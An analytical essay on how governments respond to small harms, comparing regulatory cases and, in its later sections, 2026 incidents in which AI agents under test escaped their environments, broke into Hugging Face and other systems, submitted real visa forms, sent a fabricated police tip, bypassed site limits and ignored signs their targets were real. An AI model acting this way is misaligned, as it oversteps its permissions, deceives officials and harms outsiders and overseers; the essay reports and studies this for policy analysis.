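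The SEC also acted before it knew the cause. Its joint report with the futures regulator, published on 30 September, almost four months after the approval, described how one large automated sale of futures contracts had met a market with too few buyers. After agent mishaps, the companies usually offered a cause themselves. When the SEC acted in 2010, nobody could offer one and no single company could announce a repair, so officials chose a rule that would limit the damage whatever the cause was.

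Market-wide trading pauses had existed since the crash of October 1987, so the rule extending them to individual shares was a modest step for an agency that already understood how they worked.

### The New Hampshire robocall, January 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an estimated 5,000 to 25,000 phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording, which was generated with an AI tool. No one could say whether the calls had kept anyone from voting.

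On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore need a person's consent before using one. The commission later fined Kramer $6 million, and a telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

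The commission could move this fast because the ruling interpreted an old statute and because its staff were already working on the subject. It had asked for public comments on AI and robocalls in November 2023. The calls prompted a decision that was probably coming anyway.

Kramer made the calls on purpose, so they could not be described as a bug to fix. In Stone's terms, the cause was intentional, which invites punishment. The case shows that federal regulators can issue a ruling even when nobody can measure the harm, but it is weak evidence of how the FCC would have treated an accident.

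Kramer told NBC News that he had wanted to show the need for rules on AI. He was under investigation, and the claim served his interests. If it was true, he deliberately provoked a policy reaction with an event that did almost no measurable damage, by choosing a subject, elections, that officials already cared about.

### OpenClaw in China, March 2026

Of these cases, China's response to OpenClaw is the closest to the agent mishaps because it concerned the software that deleted Yue's emails. OpenClaw became a craze in China early in 2026. At one point, hundreds of people queued outside a shop in Shenzhen for help installing it, according to Mint's *China's OpenClaw Frenzy Tests Xi's Approach to Regulate AI*.

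The official response came quickly and from several bodies:

- On 10 March the country's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, published a security advisory.
- On 11 March a vulnerability database under the industry ministry issued a list of "six dos and six don'ts".
- On 17 March the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual for users, which MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) summarised.
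- On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association followed with guidelines for users, companies and cloud providers, as Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

These documents gave advice, while the restrictions came through separate notices, which Bloomberg reported on 11 March. ThePrint carries the full report as *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices also barred employees from installing it on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and the two government bodies it asked did not immediately reply, so the evidence for the restrictions is weaker than the evidence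 for the advisories.

The authorities were acting here mainly as an employer and owner, and a government can decide what runs on its own computers without a new law. The notices did not bind private firms or the public. Mint reported the following day that China still had no regulation aimed at this kind of software and none that settled who is responsible for what an agent does.

Other parts of the Chinese state were meanwhile promoting OpenClaw. Liao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* that a Shenzhen district was offering up to 4 million yuan (about $580,000) for demonstration projects, and that a development zone in Hefei was offering up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers.

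#### Whether actual mishaps prompted the restrictions

CNCERT did claim that harm had already occurred. CGTN (2026) reported its statement that improper installation and use "have already led to several serious security concerns". *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (Global Times, 2026) mentioned "several cases involving serious security risks". Neither report identifies a case, a victim or a loss, and both phrases could describe computers that were vulnerable but not yet harmed.

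CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data, a danger that closely matches the agent mishaps. The advisory came a few weeks after Yue lost her messages, and its drafters may well have had her in mind, though the published accounts don't mention her. Mistaken deletion was one of four dangers CNCERT listed. The others were hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plug-ins and security flaws in the software, all of which attackers could exploit.

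The industry ministry's document, which Huanqiu's *工信部:使用"龙虾""六要六不要"!* (2026) reproduces in full, describes what could go wrong in office work, software operations, personal assistance and financial trading. It does not cite any incidents.

The specific stories circulating at the time are limited evidence of harm. Liao and Chen relayed a developer's account of a friend who had left a remote connection to his computer open to the internet while using OpenClaw and then found fraudulent charges on his credit card. This was a break-in, and the agent did not make the charges. Bloomberg mentioned a user whose agent had sent hundreds of unwanted messages. OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) makes more serious claims of data leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of systems. Like the monitor's entries on Replit and Amazon, it is machine-written,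 so it is better treated as a lead than as evidence of harm.

The restrictions were therefore mainly a response to feared harm. Actual mishaps may have made the fear more credible, but the published record doesn't show that any of them caused a notice. This fits poorly with the low-harm explanation, which treats the size of past harm as decisive. It fits even less well with the view that the mishaps only needed a more alarming description, because Chinese officials mostly described a different problem, the risk that an outsider could hijack a program with broad access to sensitive data.

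This security description also looked the most likely to lead to an advisory in the Replit case. It was effective in China partly for reasons that do not apply to American agencies. Mint attributed the response to worries about data, the rapid spread of a foreign technology, and the Communist Party's "instinct for stability and control".

The way OpenClaw is distributed also mattered. It is open-source software created by an Austrian programmer, and users install their own copies or get one through a cloud company. No vendor could promise officials that it had fixed every copy, so a post like Masad's would have done little to reassure them.

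The Chinese ministry's list, which is only advice, recommends requiring a second confirmation or human approval before an agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. Crane demanded something very similar from software vendors six weeks later, after PocketOS lost its database.

Other governments issued advisories later. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* appeared on 28 May 2026 and, like the Chinese documents, treated the agent as a security risk.

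### What the cases have in common

| Case | Time to official action | Standing regulator | Victims | Recurrence | Company's fixable-bug frame | Novelty of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days | Data protection authority | Consumers | One leak | Strong: fixed the same day | None: order under existing law |
| Tesla's rolling stops, 2022 | About 15 months after release | Road safety agency | None yet; other road users at risk | Built into about 54,000 cars | Weak: an intended feature | None: recall |
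| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Under a month after the video | Road safety agency | None yet; children at risk | About 20 reports in one city | Strong: cause found, software updated | None: recall |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 35 days | Securities regulator | Investors | One event | None: no single responsible company | Some: pauses for single shares |
| Robocall, 2024 | 18 days | Telecommunications regulator | Voters | One wave of calls | None: deliberate act | Little: new reading of a 1991 law |
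| OpenClaw in China, 2026 | About four months after release | Cybersecurity bodies, and the state as employer | Users; state bodies at risk | Wide use, few documented mishaps | Weak: no vendor controlled every copy | Little: advice and workplace rules |

Every row includes an existing regulator, which is partly true by definition, but the grounds on which each regulator could act are more informative. NHTSA can respond to unreasonable risk, the Italian authority to unlawful data processing, and the FCC to the type of voice used in a call. None of them has to show a minimum loss, so authorities like these can act without past harm reaching a set level.

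Having a regulator in place is not enough to ensure action. The FTC had power over deceptive or unfair practices by Replit and Cursor, but there is no public sign that it used that power. One plausible difference is that car makers and companies that handle personal data must report certain problems to their regulators, while software firms have no such duty to the FTC. The FTC also covers most of the American economy, while NHTSA has staff dedicated to finding vehicle defects.

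Describing a mishap as a fixable bug did not reliably protect companies. OpenAI and Waymo could each point to a specific fault and a repair, but regulators proceeded anyway. They did so on other grounds in Italy, and in America through a procedure that expects the maker to have a repair. This is evidence against the framing explanation where regulators have their own questions to investigate. Framing may still have an effect, since the table would not show milder treatment by an authority that accepted a company's account. Repeated incidents seem to have mattered less than one might expect, since three of the six reactions followed a single event.

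The clearest difference between these cases and the agent mishaps is who was harmed. Lemkin, Yue and Qu lost their own data through tools they had chosen to run. The children near a Waymo taxi, the people whose data OpenAI used for training and the voters who answered the phone had made no such choice. PocketOS is the closest mishap to these cases, since the rental firms had no say in Crane's use of Cursor. The comparison is therefore consistent with the version of the low-harm explanation that stresses private losses, but it counts against the version that stresses reversible losses.

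### Whether small harms have produced legislation

None of the six reactions required a new statute. Regulators used existing powers, reinterpreted an old law or approved a rule within a system Congress had already set up. The closest China came to a general rule was on 8 May 2026, when three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. A Huanqiu commentary, *为何要给"会干活的AI"立规矩?* (2026), called them China's first norms written specifically for agents and linked them to dangers that OpenClaw had exposed.

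The official explanation puts more weight on industrial policy. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, and presented the guidelines as a way to carry out an August 2025 plan under which agents and similar applications should reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. The guidelines also identify 19 uses the government wants to encourage, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines are policy guidance, not legislation, and would probably have appeared in some form without the OpenClaw craze.

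Outside AI, small harms have occasionally led to laws. In September 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee, had rented from a video shop. The list was innocuous and its publication cost him no money. Congress nevertheless passed the Video Privacy Protection Act, which President Reagan signed in November 1988. The act lets people sue over the disclosure of their rental records.

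This case shows that a small private harm can lead to a law, but its circumstances were unusual. The victim was at the centre of a national political fight, and members of Congress rented videos too, so they could easily imagine the same thing happening to them. They are less likely to have imagined losing a staging database.

In a second American case, the party responsible used a frame much like the fixable-bug frame. In February 2004, the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast for about half a second during the Super Bowl broadcast and blamed a "wardrobe malfunction". Congress raised the maximum fine for indecent broadcasts tenfold in 2006. Shortly before the game, a congressman had introduced a bill to increase the fines, so the event added support for a proposal that already had some.

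Legislators had no comparable bill ready for agent mishaps before mid-2026, at least none that dealt with deleted data. The precedents suggest that small harm makes legislation unlikely but not impossible. When a law does follow, legislators have either identified with the victim or already had a bill they wanted to pass.

### How choosing these cases distorts the comparison

The six cases in this section were chosen because an authority acted, so they make reactions to small harms look more common than they are. European data protection authorities receive more than 100,000 breach notifications a year, and very few lead to an urgent order. Xiao and colleagues found official investigations in only about a fifth of AI incidents prominent enough to reach the press.

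The selection also makes it hard to say which features mattered. Every case had an existing regulator, but so did most of the breaches that the European authorities took no action on. The agent mishaps have the opposite bias, since they attract interest partly because no regulation followed. Comparing cases chosen because regulators acted with cases chosen partly because they didn't will exaggerate any difference that happens to exist between the two groups.

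The ChatGPT leak allows a partial comparison, because it affected users in many of the roughly thirty countries that apply the GDPR. OpenAI notified the Irish authority on 23 March 2023 and says it broke down the number of affected users by country. The Irish authority sent questions on 13 April, two weeks after Italy's authority banned the service. Several others opened inquiries that spring, but only Italy's restricted it, even though the harm, the law and the company's explanation were essentially the same everywhere.

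These countries did not decide independently. Once OpenAI had begun changing its practices for Italy, the others had less reason to intervene, and a joint European task force soon took up the subject. Still, the pattern suggests that the readiness of particular officials to act matters a good deal, and neither the description nor the size of the harm explains that readiness.

A sample that includes the cases nobody pursued would be better evidence. NHTSA publishes drivers' complaints as well as its investigations and recalls. A researcher could take a random sample of software complaints that involved no injuries, record whether the maker had already announced a fix, and check whether the agency was less likely to pursue the complaints with an announced fix.

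## What happened when agents reached outside organisations and governments

The four widely known agent mishaps all hurt private people or firms, but in the second half of 2026 companies disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems and sent false or incomplete forms to governments. The harm ranged from a large break-in to forms that nobody processed, and the most trivial cases drew the sharpest official statement. These events come closer to an experiment than anything in the earlier record, although several conditions changed at once.

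### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the repository for AI models, disclosed an intrusion involving tens of thousands of automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. The models had left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and reached the live systems that run Hugging Face's service.

Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour in August, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

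The intrusion differed importantly from the Replit deletion because Hugging Face had never agreed to run OpenAI's agents. But Hugging Face was still a private company, and Kahn and Forlini gave no figure for its losses.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the test system "highly isolated". Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, dismissed that as "either a cop out or a marketing strategy" and suspected an ordinary control failure in OpenAI's laboratory. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, described the event as a loss of control that had caused real harm with no human involved. Some security experts had said for years that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and people immediately asked whether this event was the one.

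Hardly anyone who described the earlier mishaps had proposed a public remedy. This time, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent safety testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, complained that the guardrails on commercial AI models blocked legitimate security work. His company had fought off the attack with an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. He argued that defenders need models without such restrictions, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support competitive open models for the same reason. Robert Trager of Oxford University, however, expected governments to restrict open models. The same intrusion could thus be used to argue for or against restricting them, as American school shootings are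 used to argue for or against gun control.

### From "operational failure" to misalignment

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, the company had found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to live systems, belonging to three organisations in all. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, the model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

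Anthropic's explanation was similar to Amazon's account of its own interruption. The tests came from an outside partner, Irregular, and according to the instructions given to the models, they had no internet connection. They did have one, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and set-up around the model). It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real.

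Press reports differed on what kind of problem this was. Fortune (2026) referred to "real-world autonomous hacks", while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the disclosures as raising questions about how companies secure their test environments.

Six weeks after its first post, Anthropic withdrew much of its explanation. In an assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning (a tendency to disregard evidence that the systems were real) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task). The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

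The new view rested on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through its run and edited what it saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, carried on in much the same way when they made it clearer that its environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same method undermined the July reassurance, because the newest model went on attacking from most of the points where researchers restarted it. Its original decision to stop may have been luck.

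Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It found the incident while collecting records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

An official who had accepted the July explanation would therefore have been misled, though apparently not on purpose. Anthropic had identified a real fault, the open internet connection, and could have fixed it without learning that its models would also ignore signs that they were doing damage. According to the framing explanation, a company's description can remove the reason to act. In this case Anthropic publicly restored that reason after finding that its first diagnosis was incomplete. Neither Replit nor Amazon is known to have re-examined its diagnosis, so nobody can tell whether their diagnoses were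 also incomplete.

### What Washington had done by early October

American policy had begun to change before July. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fearmongering. According to Kahn and Forlini, the administration's hostility to AI rules began to ease in April, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. The executive order of early June directed federal agencies to protect their networks against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a classified process for testing advanced models. It also invited developers to hand over models 30 days before release, but specified that this should not be interpreted as a licensing scheme.

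Later that week the government took a much harder step and imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everybody, and the controls lasted two weeks. No agent had harmed anyone in that case, so officials were acting on the risk that someone might misuse a capable model.

Bloomberg reported the week before OpenAI's announcement that the White House was also considering a private standards body for AI, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. A later proposal for such a body would therefore not be evidence that the Hugging Face intrusion changed anybody's mind.

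The reactions after July were more varied than anything that followed the earlier mishaps:

- Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach.
- The FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September.
- On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".
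- On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate policy and recommend how the government should oversee AI. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

The FTC investigation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. If so, the intrusion cannot have prompted it. The Senate investigation is the clearest case of a reaction to the intrusion.

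Legislators responded to the Hugging Face breach with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that excludes incidents in structured testing. The bill would not have covered the breach itself, which began in a structured test, or Anthropic's four intrusions, which all happened in tests.

There is a case for such an exemption, since developers run these tests to provoke dangerous behaviour and might run fewer if each result created a legal duty. But that argument applies only to behaviour that stays inside the test, so a legislator could exempt contained results and still cover any test that affects an outsider. SB 53 has a narrower exemption, only for its clause on models that deceive their developers. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, made the broader complaint to Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover what developers do with models internally.

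### Twenty visa forms and a false tip

The smallest and most informative case was the misuse of outside websites by Claude models, which Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The models had run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and wrote that the cases "had minimal real-world impact".

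One of Anthropic's models submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the State Department's public form. They were incomplete, so nobody processed them, according to a department spokesman quoted by NDTV Profit. Anthropic had left out these details, which the department supplied, but it probably had this case in mind when it described a test in which an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, when the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form on the live site.

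MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, dates the 20 applications to between May and August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who counted one application in May and 19 in August. The two accounts are compatible, but the official's is better to use because it comes from the agency that received the forms and shows that the applications were not spread evenly over the four months. Anthropic told the department on 8 October.

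On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* pointed out that the page did not describe a suspect. The model's instructions barred some actions but not submitting forms, and Anthropic thought the model had been producing sample text rather than trying to deceive.

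The department's system filtered the message as spam, so it never reached the centre that would have acted on it. The police still objected to "the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information" as if it came from a witness, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic found the message on 28 September and told the police on 8 October, after a technical review, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

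No AI-specific law required any of these reports. Nobody was injured, so California's SB 53 did not apply, and New York's act had not yet taken effect. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic would have met it several days early.

### What "not optional" means

The task force's leaders issued a statement the same day, which Curi and colleagues published in full. They wrote that Anthropic had contacted them to disclose "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They demanded that it immediately inform everyone affected and provide remediation services to them and to "any harmed Americans". They added that all AI companies must report incidents involving their models and repair the damage, and that the process "is not optional".

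Anthropic wrote of unintended actions, while the task force described the same forms as fraud. In ordinary legal use, fraud involves an intention to deceive, and federal law punishes false statements to the government only when somebody makes them knowingly and wilfully. According to the published facts, nobody at Anthropic did so. In Stone's terms, officials moved the event from an inadvertent cause towards an intentional one, which makes punishment seem appropriate.

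The statement has little legal force, however. It cites no statute and relies instead on the president's decision to create the task force and on a memorandum of understanding with developers, presumably the voluntary accord of September. An American agency can impose a duty on private companies only under a power that Congress has given it, and it normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments first. The task force had not done so. Curi and colleagues also noted that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear.

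Officials' next steps support this reading. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the meeting had not discussed any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was assigned to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, cited the visa forms as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The requirement was therefore not yet in force. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) and other news reports of a mandate were repeating the administration's own description.

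If the 120 days run from the charter's adoption, the task force's recommendations are due on 12 February 2027. Any official proposal in response to the visa forms will therefore have taken at least four months.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires of companies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Nothing: early access to models is voluntary | None |
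| Export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic | Stop foreign access to two models | Existing export law; lifted after two weeks |
| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | Several AI developers | Answer any legal demands for information | Existing consumer law |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and outside auditors, by promise | None |
| Task force statement, 9 October | All AI companies, according to the task force | Report incidents and repair harm | None stated |

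Companies may comply anyway. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. A developer that signed the accord, promised to report incidents and then hid one would risk FTC action. Anthropic also knew from June that the government could shut off its newest models within days on other grounds. But such a threat depends on whether particular officials are friendly or hostile, and small developers and injured outsiders can't rely on it.

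The statement belongs near the bottom of the scale from advisory to treaty because it binds nobody, although it is worded as an order and one of its writers runs a standing regulator.

### What the visa forms isolate

The harm in October was smaller than in any of the four main mishaps. A department that handles millions of visa applications a year received 20 forms that it could discard, and a spam filter caught the tip. PocketOS's customers had spent a weekend rebuilding their bookings, and some of them couldn't trade, yet no American authority is known to have said anything about it. If officials responded only to the amount of damage, PocketOS would have drawn the stronger reaction.

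Anthropic had also described the cases as minor and invited readers to judge them by their effects, which was close to the low-harm explanation. As a remedy, it cut off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. The task force acknowledged that the activity had stopped but made its demands anyway. Earlier, a claimed repair had seemed to leave an authority with nothing to do, but in October officials still asked who had been told, who would clean up and what would prevent a repeat.

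Only the version of the low-harm explanation that stresses private losses allows for a reaction when a small harm affects public victims and is described mildly. The October case is therefore evidence for that version, and against the idea that a company can settle a matter by calling it small and repaired.

Framing may still matter. When an agent deletes a private database, officials learn about it from the victim, the company and the press, and may adopt one of their descriptions. But if an agent submits forms to the State Department, the government is the victim and can describe the event itself. Clayton did not need a journalist to tell him what had happened or a campaigner to explain why it mattered. A government victim changes both the kind of harm and its description, so the two causes cannot be fully separated even here.

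### What else had changed by October

The other difficulty is that October 2026 was unlike July 2025 in several ways that had nothing to do with visa forms.

Officials were already alert because the Mythos announcement, the June controls and the Hugging Face intrusion had all come within six months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Kahn and Forlini in July that the intrusion might not lead to regulation on its own, but that regulators now had enough cases to see a trend. In 2025, the same 20 forms would quite possibly have caused no more than an irritated email.

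The task force was five days old, and one of its priorities was to establish how companies report incidents. A new body with that job would be inclined to draw attention to the first suitable case. This seriously weakens the comparison, because before 4 October no office existed that would naturally have issued such a statement. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* noted that OpenAI's models had earlier broken into government websites in Australia and the United States. Those cases also had public victims. OpenAI disclosed the American ones in September, and a few days later the White House presented a voluntary accord. The October statement may therefore have required both a public victim and an office ready to write it.

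Anthropic disclosed the cases itself. Neither the State Department nor the police had known that an AI agent was responsible, so without the company's report there would have been nothing to react to. Any count of such events may therefore be too low. Public bodies receive a great deal of spam and many unfinished forms, and agents may have been sending some of these for months. An AI specialist cited by Mint suspected that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Disclosure may also have softened the response, since the task force could have been much harsher with a company it had caught. Or it may have made the response harsher, because officials objected to how long the report had taken, and a company that reported nothing would have avoided that complaint.

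The government was in a long quarrel with Anthropic. After the company resisted certain military uses of its models, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a procurement risk. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation (Avcioglu, 2026, *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions*). The quarrel gave the administration a reason to choose the word "fraudulent", but it cannot have been the only motive, because the demand covers every developer, including companies on better terms with the White House.

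These conditions were the same for all the cases in Anthropic's own report, so they are easier to compare. The company disclosed all the cases on one day, to the same task force, in the same tone. The worst in technical terms was probably at a university, where Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a public analysis tool and ran its own commands on the server. Reporters and officials still concentrated on the visa forms and the tip, which went through pages that anyone can use, and Clayton singled out the visa case a week later.

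This comparison also has weaknesses. A made-up witness in a murder case is a better story than a misused calculation tool, regardless of who receives it. The university was also anonymous, so nobody could ask it for comment, whereas the State Department and the police spoke to the press. The task force's statement covered "other systems" as well as the government's, but its leaders justified it by the federal government's duty to protect its own systems and information, a reason that would not have applied to Lemkin or Crane.

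Public victims probably lowered the level of harm needed for an official statement by a good deal. The evidence is much weaker for binding rules, because the visa forms had not led to one by mid-October. Binding rules may depend more on cases accumulating. Curi and colleagues attributed the pressure on Washington to incidents that "stack up", which would make the visa forms the latest addition.

### Whether the developers' own alarm made the difference

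Another explanation for what happened in the second half of 2026 is that officials noticed these events because the developers themselves presented their agents' conduct as alarming. On this account, more serious cases had earlier passed without comment. If that is right, the developers' emphasis mattered more than the size of the harm or who the victim was.

The sequence in July gives this some support. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, but the reactions that Kahn and Forlini collected came after OpenAI's announcement, as did Anthropic's search of its records. The damage was the same on both dates, but by the second, people had learned who had done it. That was new information, not just a new description, so the comparison is not a pure test of framing.

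The developers did not play the subject down. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had connected the incidents to a debate about pacing the development of the most advanced models and argued that industry-wide pacing requires coordination with government. OpenAI did not call for more regulation in the first days after the intrusion, but in September it asked for mandatory national rules. Masad and Cooper never suggested anything similar after the database deletions.

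The claim about more serious earlier cases is harder to assess. In 25 of the incidents on METR's list, an agent went beyond its task and tried to conceal something, and Anthropic had disclosed most of the public cases without drawing much notice. But METR scores an agent's conduct, not the damage it caused. Anthropic's January intrusion was clearly serious, though officials could not have ignored it before August, when the company itself found it.

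Kahn and Forlini noted that many people had long seen developers' warnings as marketing, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. An announcement that a model had hacked a company on its own could be taken as an admission or a boast. This suspicion may be why warnings about hypothetical models had so little effect before July and an actual intrusion had more.

The October case is the strongest evidence against the argument. Anthropic drew attention to its findings by publishing them and briefing the White House, but it called them minor and "significantly less severe" than the intrusions it had reported in July and September. If officials based their level of alarm on the developers', they should have reacted less strongly than they had to those intrusions. Instead, the task force demanded that the whole industry report its incidents.

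## What it takes to move diplomats

The US government could deal with the visa forms on its own. An American company had sent them to an American department, and the task force demanded answers without asking another country. Diplomats have less power because no government can order another to act. Each has to agree, and usually does so only to get something it could not get alone.

### Why the bar is different

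A domestic regulator needs a legal power and a reason to use it. For states to act together, the harm must also cross a border or threaten one of the states itself, and another state must have something to offer, such as information, restraint or authority over the company responsible. The Replit deletion met neither condition, because it harmed only Lemkin and no other state had anything to offer.

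Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that even a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can handle it. Countries need each other when no single authority has a full view of the incident, power over whoever caused it and the ability to act in time. If a company trains a system in one country and a customer runs it in a second, with effects in a third, each authority sees only part of the incident.

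A harm can also cross borders without leading to a treaty. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices around the world. It did far more damage than any agent mishap, but no treaty followed. CrowdStrike had the fix, so governments had little to offer one another.

### Eight questions for an incident

Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

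1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? Assessors keep doubtful cases while they look for more evidence.
2. Does an existing law exclude the field, as the EU's AI Act excludes military uses?
3. Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
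4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, assessors add up the harm. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has the harm in any one category, such as physical injury or financial loss, reached "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Has the harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that one country cannot contain?
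7. If the incident is over, does any permanent damage affect other countries?
8. Did people narrowly avoid a severe harm, through a failure that could recur at other developers or in other countries? This leads to an alert.

The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth follows EU financial regulation and would cover small losses that add up, which SB 53 does not.

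The team published two versions that treat severity differently. In the longer version's flowchart, a severe harm leads straight to escalation even if it stays within one country. The shorter version also requires the harm to spread across borders, which fits the team's argument better.

#### Ten test cases

The team tried the procedure on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation:

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's coding agent for espionage
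- sexualised deepfakes, which the AI company xAI's model Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour
- signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts among roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users
- a Russian campaign of AI-written false news
- a related effort to plant propaganda where developers collect training data

Both alerts involved agents. In one, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and could have taken about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Neither event did much measurable harm, so the procedure can produce alerts for small incidents.

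The team discarded an alleged poison plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. It also discarded a school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities beforehand about the attacker's conversations. It discarded the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets as well, though it thought this case would otherwise have scored the highest severity. The team's framework proposes no exclusions of its own but defers to those in existing law.

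The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm. Neither the deepfakes nor the ChatGPT case reached "severe" in any category, because the scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity and makes no adjustment for child victims. The team gives conflicting accounts of which criterion flagged the deepfakes, crediting severity in one passage and cross-border spread in another. Nearly every case also depended on data that only companies held. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some cases left no trace in developers' systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered the influence campaigns.

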